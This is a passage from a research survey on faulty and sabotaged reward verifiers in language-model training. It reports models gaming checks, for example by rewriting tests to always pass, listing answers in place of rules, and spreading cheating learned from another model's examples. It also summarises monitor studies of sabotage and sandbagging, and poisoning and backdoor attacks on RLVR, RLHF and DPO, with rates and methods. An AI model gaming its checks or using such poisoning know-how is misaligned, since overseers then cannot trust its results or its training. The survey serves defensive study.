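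Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less Is More*, had 150 people review a code change and asked some of them to focus on security, which made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. A detailed checklist brought no significant further improvement. The effect of the instruction helps explain why readers recognized the 2003 backdoor so quickly. It also supports asking every reviewer to look for security faults, which requires no opinion about the contributor.

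Researchers who study how to supervise untrusted AI systems have come closer to testing Viro's claim, because they can tell a model to commit sabotage and so know which of its work is sabotaged. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to programming problems, some with a deliberate backdoor. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rated how suspicious each solution looked, and a human checked the most suspicious ones. This caught more backdoors than checking solutions at random, so the sabotage left some trace that a model could detect.

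Later experiments used stronger models and more realistic work. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, and had other models monitor them by reading the record of what they did. The best monitor scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, Ward and colleagues (2025) had agents sabotage machine-learning projects, for example by planting backdoors in the models they trained. Monitors were fairly good at detecting this, but had more trouble noticing when an agent deliberately performed below its ability, which is much easier to explain as an honest failure.

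These results don't refute Viro, because the monitors mainly had to separate sabotage from ordinary work, while he was asking whether anyone could separate it from honest faults. A monitor could score well just by noticing that something was wrong with the code. Testing his claim directly would require giving reviewers deliberate and accidental faults of the same kind and seriousness and asking them which were which. The models that write code and the models that check it have also improved a lot since 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what either can do now.

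Even an excellent detector would mostly flag honest mistakes, because sabotage is so much rarer. A detector that flagged 90% of deliberate faults and only 1% of accidental ones would be 90 times as likely to flag an act of sabotage as an honest mistake. But with starting odds of 1,470 to 1 in favor of an honest mistake, a flagged commit would still be about 16 times as likely to be an honest mistake as sabotage.

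## How do honest verifier bugs arise, and what does training do with them?

Researchers have measured how often several kinds of honest fault occur in reward code, and Gupta and Joshi collected many of these rates from other teams' audits. They found that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker examines and who built it. Programs that compare an answer with a stored solution mostly err by rejecting right answers, while human-written test suites and language-model judges more often accept wrong ones.

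### Answer checkers that are too strict

At least 99% of the answers that mathematics checkers accept are right, according to one audit in the survey. But the checkers accept only 86 to 93% of right answers on average, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions. Another team re-examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses differed from the stored solution only in language, formatting or notation.

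Many of these errors come from a checker's settings. One 2026 audit took reference answers, rewrote them in mathematically equivalent forms, and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of them.

The same audit found a checker that erred in the other direction, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the stored solution was 10,000 or more. A tolerance proportional to the answer would have this effect. Such a tolerance makes sense for measurements but not for counting problems.

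Sometimes the checker works and the stored solution is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to be translated into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%).

### Tests that are too weak

MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has only three tests for each problem. The survey reports that these tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But when researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, so the larger set had wrongly rejected the rest.

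Tests for realistic software tasks also accept some incorrect code. In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing bugs in real projects, an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches that would pass. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when limited to one attempt. These figures measure how many tasks have tests that a deliberate search can defeat, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes.

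Tests written by a language model can have the opposite problem and reject correct patches. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close the holes had this defect.

Ray gives two more examples of faulty code verifiers. One runs only the tests the model can see. The other treats whatever the program prints as evidence that it works.

### Scores that the model can influence

A language-model judge reads the response it is scoring, so the wording of a response can affect its verdict. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Researchers have got judges to approve a response that was just a colon. When one team trained a model against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's responses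 became the words "Thought Process:".

Other scoring programs run on a machine where the model can change files. If the model can edit the tests, it can pass them without solving the problem. The survey cites a study in which 13 leading models working with tools exploited the scoring script in between 0% and 22.3% of attempts, depending on the model.

### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a*, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a, so

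```
expected reward = p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a
                = a + (1 - a - b)p
```

If a verifier has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a model that is right 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.31, and one that is right 40% of the time earns 0.38. The ten-point gain in accuracy raises the reward by 0.07, where a perfect verifier would raise it by 0.10. Training still favors right answers, but the signal is 70% as strong. The first *a* in the formula makes no difference to training, because it adds the same amount to every answer and training compares answers with one another.

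If a + b equals 1, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so it carries no information about correctness. If a + b is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They scored each program with the tests and then changed some of the scores at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. The results are averages over five runs.

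| Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | Signal left (1 − a − b) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved as long as a + b was below 1, hardly changed at 1, and lost nearly all its ability just above it. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that, below 1, a model trained with a noisy verifier eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. The experiment doesn't settle this, because they stopped every run after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

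False positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same signal strength, and a likely reason is the low starting accuracy. A verifier that rejects all wrong answers and 70% of right ones gives few rewards, all of them for right answers. If it instead accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones, it gives many rewards, but only about 17% of them go to right answers at the start.

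### One group of eight answers

Many RLVR systems use group-relative training, which compares the rewards of a model's answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. The best-known version calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary.

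Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of them correct, and the verifier wrongly accepts one of the other six. Three answers get a reward of 1 and five get 0.

```
average reward     = 3/8 = 0.375
standard deviation = sqrt(0.375 x 0.625) = about 0.484

accepted answers:  (1 - 0.375) / 0.484 = about  1.29
rejected answers:  (0 - 0.375) / 0.484 = about -0.77
```

The wrong answer gets the same advantage as the two right ones, so training reinforces it just as strongly. With a perfect verifier, the right answers would have had an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong one about −0.58. The error therefore also weakens the reinforcement of the right answers.

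The training program uses only the eight rewards, so it would calculate the same advantages whether the fault in the verifier was a programmer's mistake or sabotage.

If the verifier accepts all eight answers, each answer's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, even if most of the answers were wrong.

### Errors that a model can learn

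If a verifier's errors are random, no particular kind of wrong answer earns more reward than the others in the long run, so the model doesn't learn to favor any of them. But if the verifier always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, such as a particular phrase, those answers earn the full reward. Training then makes them more common, and the false-positive rate rises.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one fault at a time to the checker and trained two small models. With the exact checker, the models went from about 20% of answers right to about 90%.

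In one set of runs, the faulty checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still worked through most sums properly. Its accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up the program's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

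The formula for random errors would not have predicted this collapse. The checker never rejected a right answer, so b was 0 and a + b could not go above 1. The formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This checker always accepted one kind of response, and those responses were wrong more often than the rest, so accuracy fell as they became more common.

Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept answers that were close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving because almost all its attempts earned the same reward. They then halved the range of accepted answers, so that only errors on one side of the correct value passed. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.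 A checker's error rate before training can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will harm the model.

Faults that reject right answers were less harmful, though they had odd effects. One checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Of the two models trained with it, one switched to Chinese and the other repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but more slowly than usual.

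Training doesn't always teach a model to exploit a verifier bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that when a model was trained with MBPP's weak tests, which accept some incorrect programs, these leaks raised the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Those programs may have had too little in common for the model to learn a pattern from them.

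### Lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of fault that a careful programmer could easily leave in a verifier. Each task describes some trains and states which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so the checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the task. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

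To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still passes, but an answer that only lists trains by name fails.

GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, passed with a list on 368 of 1,000 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest. The full GPT-5 did so on only four tasks. GPT-5 mini never did it at the lowest reasoning effort, but did it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training, such as GPT-4o, never did it.

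Helff and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes the behavior. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models they tested had RLVR training but produced no lists. The third OLMo model, which had more RLVR training than its otherwise similar predecessor, produced 13 lists.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the faulty checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the faulty checker, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250. After that the reward kept rising while the true score leveled off, until they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, there was almost no gap. The two runs differed only in the checker, but the experiment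 was small, with one run of each.

In some answers, GPT-5 wrote the list as a logical rule, which made it look more like a proper solution. The paper suggests that training may encourage models to conceal such shortcuts. But the task required a rule, so the model may only have been following the format. As with a suspicious patch, we can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

### Tests that the model can rewrite

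*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one for its solution and one with the test, and it earns the reward if the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers could count exactly how often a model got the reward without solving the puzzle.

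They first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone. Six of them got better at the puzzle and didn't tamper with the test. Two learned to cheat, including Qwen2.5-3B, which changed the target to a number it could reach. By the end, it cheated on about 60% of puzzles.

The researchers then added a common preliminary step, training the model on a stronger model's example solutions. They collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, in which o4-mini had altered the test when it couldn't find a solution. The filter kept them because it used the same faulty test.

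Two of the six models that had behaved well before now began to cheat heavily within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B was cheating on 96% of puzzles, nearly always by replacing the test with one that always passed. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero. A verifier fault can therefore spread to a new model through another model's saved answers.

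The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Here the models cheated differently, by copying expected results from the visible tests into their programs, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to overwrite one file.

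*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a later experiment with the same puzzle, in which 10% of the example solutions were cheats. Training on the test result alone again quickly led to cheating. Adding a second reward for resembling the examples prevented most of the cheating, presumably because most of the examples were honest.

### How much damage each fault does

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where they could calculate the true quality of every response, which nobody can do for most tasks. This let them measure exactly how far a faulty verifier steers a model away from good responses. Their model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation gets the highest true score if it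 names those features and no others.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several faulty verifiers. An exact verifier also scored every response but did not affect training. Where the table shows two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough to settle the decision, however many it includes | 0.667, 0.639 |
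| Rewards naming the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the response says "allow" or "block" correctly | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Works from an outdated set of rules, with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |

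Training with the two verifiers that ignored extra features led the model to pad its explanations. In a typical case, the model named eight features when only three had determined the decision. By the end, one of these verifiers gave an average score of 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

The verifier that checked only the decision harmed training in a different way. The model nearly always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps every response in a group earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

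The outdated rules did little harm because the verifier still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Group-relative training depends mainly on that ranking, so a model can still train well when every score is wrong.

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that, for the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that score too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too harshly. They then repeated parts of the experiment with different software, models and settings. The verifier that accepted any sufficient set of features lowered the true score in all ten repetitions, compared with exact training. But the losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and several attempts to explain the difference failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which faults lead models to learn bad habits, but weak evidence about how much harm to expect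 from them.

### Why studies disagree about noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and reversed some of the test results at random. The model's score was within one percentage point of the 0.89 it reached with clean results when 20% were reversed, and within about two points when 30% were. The true loss could be somewhat larger, since the margin of error at 20% extends to almost three points.

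Zhu and Kang came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose stored solutions were all wrong, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data. It did no better than a model that was rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. They also tested real mistakes, using examples from BIRD. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

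These results are compatible because the errors were of different kinds. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so the errors tended to cancel out, whereas a wrong stored solution stays wrong every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong solutions also came from the base model they were training, so the model could earn rewards by repeating mistakes it already tended to make.

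The effect of an error also depends on how many rewards it changes at once. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for whole groups of answers. This reverses the sign of the advantages in the affected groups and leaves the other groups intact. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average signal still points the right way, at 60% of its normal strength. Errors in individual answers scramble the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, these errors reduced the model's best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, while reversing whole groups reduced it only to 0.891. Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs.

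The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of damage. Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier misread each of ten features 15% of the time, so it made at least one mistake in about 80% of responses.

Some of the apparent tolerance came from mislabeled data. An earlier study reported that training on entirely wrong solutions came within 5% of training on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that study's data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" solutions were correct.

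Training recipes also differ, and many include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the model settles where the penalty and the reward balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves it with lower accuracy however long training continues. In one study with this penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

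A model can even improve when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards, but Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reproduce the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Gains on MATH-500 are therefore poor evidence that training tolerates noise. The choice of model affects the rest of this research too, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

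## What is known about deliberate reward poisoning?

An attacker could corrupt a model through its rewards by altering any of four things. Published attacks on language models have concentrated on the first three.

| What the attacker alters | What goes wrong | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | The verifier marks correctly, but some of the questions are malicious | Yes, recently |
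| Human preference labels | The records of which answers people preferred are false | Yes, many since 2023 |
| A learned reward model | A model trained to predict people's preferences gives misleading scores | Yes, usually by way of the labels |
| The verifier's own code | The program that marks the answers returns wrong rewards | Mostly in studies of honest errors |

### When poisoning can succeed

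Most theory on reward poisoning concerns learners simpler than language models. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved an exact condition for poisoning to succeed in linear Markov decision processes.

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the learner picks an action in its current state, gets a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is called an episode. In a linear Markov decision process, a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action, and the rewards and probabilities are weighted sums of those features.

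The attacker has a target policy, which is a rule for what the learner should do in each state. The attacker also knows the whole environment, sees every reward before the learner does, and can replace it. The cost of the attack is the total amount of change:

```
cost = sum over all steps of |true reward - altered reward|
```

An attack succeeds if, as the number of episodes grows, the share in which the learner departs from the target policy and the average cost per episode both fall towards zero. The theorem concerns whether an attacker can do this to any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

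To find out, the attacker looks for a set of false rewards that meets three requirements:

1. In every state the target policy visits, the target action is worth more than any alternative by at least some gap ε, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one.
2. The reward for the target action is the true one.
3. The false rewards are still weighted sums of the features, with weights inside a fixed limit.

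If ε* is the largest gap the attacker can achieve, the attack can succeed exactly when ε* is greater than zero. This means poisoning takes few changes when the attacker can make every alternative look worse without altering the reward for the behavior it wants. The learner then gives up the alternatives, so the attacker has less and less to change.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between three settings of a dial, with true rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which fall on a straight line as the linear model requires here. An attacker who wants the learner to choose setting 3 can leave its reward at 0.2 and report 0 for setting 1 and 0.1 for setting 2. These rewards also fall on a straight line, and setting 3 now looks best by 0.1. The attacker has to lower the reward by 0.8 each time the learner tries setting 1 and by 0.4 each time it tries setting 2, but doesn't have to change the reward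 for setting 3.

An attacker who wants setting 2 can't do this. A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat, so the attacker can at best produce a three-way tie. That makes ε* zero, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a case intrinsically robust.

The analysis also covers an attacker who has to learn about the environment during the attack. Under further conditions, and against a particular type of learner, the cost grows no faster than roughly the number of episodes to the power of 3/4, so sixteen times as many episodes raise it by a factor of at most about eight. Even if this attacker finds no way to succeed by calculation, another method might work.

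The researchers tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. Real tasks are rarely linear, so they trained linear approximations and collected 100 classified as vulnerable under the theory and 100 classified as robust. The learner adopted the attacker's behavior in 97 to 100% of the vulnerable cases, depending on the task, and the attack failed in 88 to 93% of the robust ones. However, two approximations of the same task could be classified differently, and the researchers give no guarantee for the original task.

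The theorem is of limited use for judging a poisoned verifier. Nobody has shown that training a language model fits its assumptions, and its definition of cost doesn't suit a program that gives false rewards automatically. For example, nearly every reward was undeserved by the end of training with the "python" checker that Egashira and colleagues used. That attack would have a very high cost under the theorem's definition, but a saboteur would only have to change the program once, and the cost would matter only if somebody was comparing the rewards with the true scores.

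### Attacks that leave the verifier alone

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, without changing the verifier. The resulting models gave harmful answers 60 to 76% of the time when test requests included the attackers' trigger, and otherwise behaved much like models trained on clean data.

An attacker can also poison the answers. In decentralized training, several participants generate and share answers, then each scores all the answers and trains its own model on them. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) made one in four participants malicious and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding. The honest participants used the correct reward function throughout.

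| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | How often they did it by the end |
|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase into their reasoning | Almost 100% |
| Claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% |
| Use a software library chosen by the attacker | Over 50% |

The first result took only about 40 rounds of training. The attack worked because the verifier checked the final answer, while training reinforced everything the model wrote before it. Correct reward code therefore does not guarantee safe training. Someone who found strange behavior in a model also could not conclude that its verifier was at fault.

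### Preference labels and learned reward models

For many tasks, such as giving polite advice, no program can check the answer, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores new answers during training, much as a verifier would.

Researchers first attacked this process in 2023 and 2024. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes several of these attacks, including one that made a reward model score wrong answers highly whenever a trigger appeared. According to *GREAT* (2025), corrupting 1 to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model's behavior. *SAFER* (2025) cites smaller figures from 2024. An attack on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the labels without a separate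 reward model, corrupted 0.5% of the data, and an attack that manipulated a reward model corrupted 0.3%.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) is a theoretical study of how few false comparisons an attacker would need to impose a chosen policy. It shows that a finite number is enough if that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Flipping 5% of the labels used to train the reward model had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in an earlier stage of training while leaving the labels clean. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. DPO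 was easier to attack, and flipping 2% of the labels made one model comply every time.

Guo and colleagues also found RLHF harder to poison than either RLVR or ordinary training on examples. One reason may be that a label affects the model only indirectly. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker who can only flip existing labels therefore has less control than one who can set the rewards.

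Attacks on direct preference optimization (DPO) don't always work well. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models criticize AI without being asked. The models learned to rank the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but that preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. The paper suggests this happened because DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better, but doesn't directly make the model likely to write the better one. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless the training method and the attacker's goal are also known.

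Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage of training separately can miss an attack spread over several. Such testing might also miss a verifier fault that does no harm to a clean model, but they didn't test verifiers. They left out group-relative training with rule-based rewards because it uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip. They correctly call it "essentially robust" to that kind of poisoning, but this doesn't cover someone who rewrites the rules. Blagoev and colleagues similarly set aside attacks on the reward model because RLVR uses verifiable rewards.

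### The verifier's own code

Researchers have tampered directly with rewards in older kinds of reinforcement learning, where the learner is typically a robot or a game player. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes an early example, TrojDRL, which changed what the learner saw and the rewards it received to make it misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. Later attacks achieved the same effect while poisoning fewer moments of training.

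*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) argues that such attacks assume unrealistic access, such as control of the training machine's memory. It instead demonstrates an attack that alters the code of the simulator in which a robot learns and leaves the rewards unchanged. The resulting backdoor carried over to real robots. This closely parallels a poisoned verifier, since in both cases the attacker changes a supporting program that the developer trusts. The objection about access is weaker for a verifier, because anyone who can get a change accepted into the reward code can alter the rewards without touching the machine's memory.

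The closest tests on language models are the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately put faults into their verifiers to study honest errors. Their results should also hold for a saboteur who introduced the same faults. But most of the faults were meant to resemble ordinary mistakes, so the results don't show how well an attacker could do with faults chosen for a particular aim. The "python" checker is the closest to such a fault, since the researchers picked the word.

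In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attacker runs the whole training process. The researchers put a backdoor into a coding model, which made it worse at ordinary tasks, and then restored its ability using reinforcement learning with a verifier. They mention that the attacker could also adjust the reward to keep the backdoor effective. That would be deliberate manipulation of a verifier, but not verifier poisoning in the usual sense, because the attacker would own the verifier and the victim would be whoever used the model afterwards.

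### Has anyone done it in practice?

A search on 6 December 2026 found no public case of someone deliberately altering a verifier or training environment in real use. The search covered research papers and news about hijacked software packages, but not general news, so it could easily have missed one. Companies also have little reason to publicize such an incident, and a successful deniable fault would look like an ordinary bug.

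There have been related incidents. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It didn't say that the intern had tampered with rewards. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes an attack on training data in which someone known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories to backdoor DeepSeek-R1. The paper also warns that AI companies watch for poisoned data from the internet but may underestimate insiders in the later stages of training, when RLVR takes place.

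Outsiders have repeatedly got malicious code into software that AI developers use. The four 2026 attacks below all went through PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

- **March:** Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to many companies' language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through another compromised tool.
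- **April:** The target was PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. The developer's advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), reports code that apparently collected passwords and keys. It ran as soon as a developer's program loaded the library, according to Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*.
- **October:** Attackers compromised LiteLLM again. They used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, as Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported.
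- **November:** Two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, for building AI agents, contained a program that stole credentials. They came from the genuine publisher's account, so OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) concludes that trusting the publisher would not have protected anyone.

In all four cases the malware targeted credentials, and none of these reports mentions altered rewards. But the attackers had code running on developers' machines, and in at least one case it could have done more than steal credentials. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the October malware could load further code from a remote server. On a machine used for training, such code might have been able to change a verifier.

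Nobody could pass off a password stealer as a mistake, but a saboteur who wanted deniability could use the credentials it stole. The agent-framework malware requested new access tokens for GitHub's automated build system. The October attack on LiteLLM had already shown that someone with stolen tokens can submit a change and approve it under other people's names.

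## Which checks find a hidden fault without settling intent?

Stolen tokens can make a project's records look normal, but developers can also look for hidden faults by watching what a program does when it runs or by inspecting the answers that training has rewarded. Most of these checks don't need a theory about the code's author, so they avoid the guesswork that went wrong in April 2021. But a developer who finds a fault this way may still not know whether it was deliberate.

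### Who made the change

Git lets users enter any name and email address in their settings and copies these into each commit, so the name on a commit proves little about who made it.

A signed commit is harder to forge. The developer keeps a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Git calculates a short digest of the change, its message and the names attached to it, and signs the digest with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this commit. Signing would probably have exposed the 2003 entries under David Miller's name at once, since the intruder is unlikely to have had his key.

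Few people sign their commits, however. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., NDSS 2025) examined 50,328 GitHub projects that other software depends on. It reports that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and 72.1% of projects had no signed commits. Only 2.0% of users had signed all of theirs. This last figure matters most for catching forgeries, because an unsigned commit is suspicious only if the person named on it always signs.

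These numbers partly reflect older practice, since the sample favored established projects and included their whole history. By 2023, about half of new commits were signed. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website, and those signatures made up nearly three quarters of all signatures in the study.

A failed signature check is also weak evidence of forgery. About 18% of signatures of the most common type could not be verified, usually because the public key was missing from GitHub. A commit uploaded by someone other than its named author is weak evidence too, because this happens routinely when a maintainer accepts someone's patch or an automated account uploads the commit.

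A signature can't show that a change is harmless. Jia Tan's signatures were genuine, and a signature on the commit with the stray dot would have been too. A valid signature gives some evidence of who made a change, but almost none of why they made it. It makes it harder for the key's owner to blame somebody else, although a thief may have used the key.

### Whether the release matches the source

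A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Users can then check that a finished program comes from the published source. This would expose code that an intruder adds on the build server, as happened at SolarWinds. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* points out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. The check would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because everyone who built from the compromised archive would have reproduced the same backdoor.

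Comparing the archive with the repository could reveal tampering, but it would also flag the many honest archives that contain extra generated files. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the database project PostgreSQL has solved this by making its archive reproducible. Anybody can regenerate the archive from the repository, extra files included, and check whether it matches. Each project has to set this up for itself, so the practice will probably spread slowly. Distributions could also build from the repository instead of using these archives. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, often does so, but doing it for xz is circular because NixOS needs xz to unpack the tools for that build.

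Malka proposes building the program from both the archive and the repository and comparing the results. Harmless extra files should not change the finished program. When he tried this on a clean version of xz, the two copies of liblzma were identical.

The two copies were also identical for the backdoored version, because the hidden code installed itself only on certain distributions, not including NixOS. When he changed the build settings to activate the backdoor, the copy built from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the other was 210. He concedes that his article's title is "a little bit catchy", since NixOS's normal build would have revealed nothing. The difference should have appeared on a distribution that the backdoor did target.

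The method also requires programs that build reproducibly. xz did so in all 17 versions of NixOS's basic tools that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023, but in 12 of those versions one or two other packages did not.

Comparing a build from the repository with a build from the archive can reveal a change whether it came from sabotage or a packaging mistake. A difference also shows that the change entered after the code left the repository, which narrows the search to whoever made the archive. If the harmful change is in the repository, both builds contain it and the comparison finds nothing.

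### What the program does when it runs

Checks on a program's behavior can catch a harmful change even if a trusted author made it openly. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that does such checks, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026.

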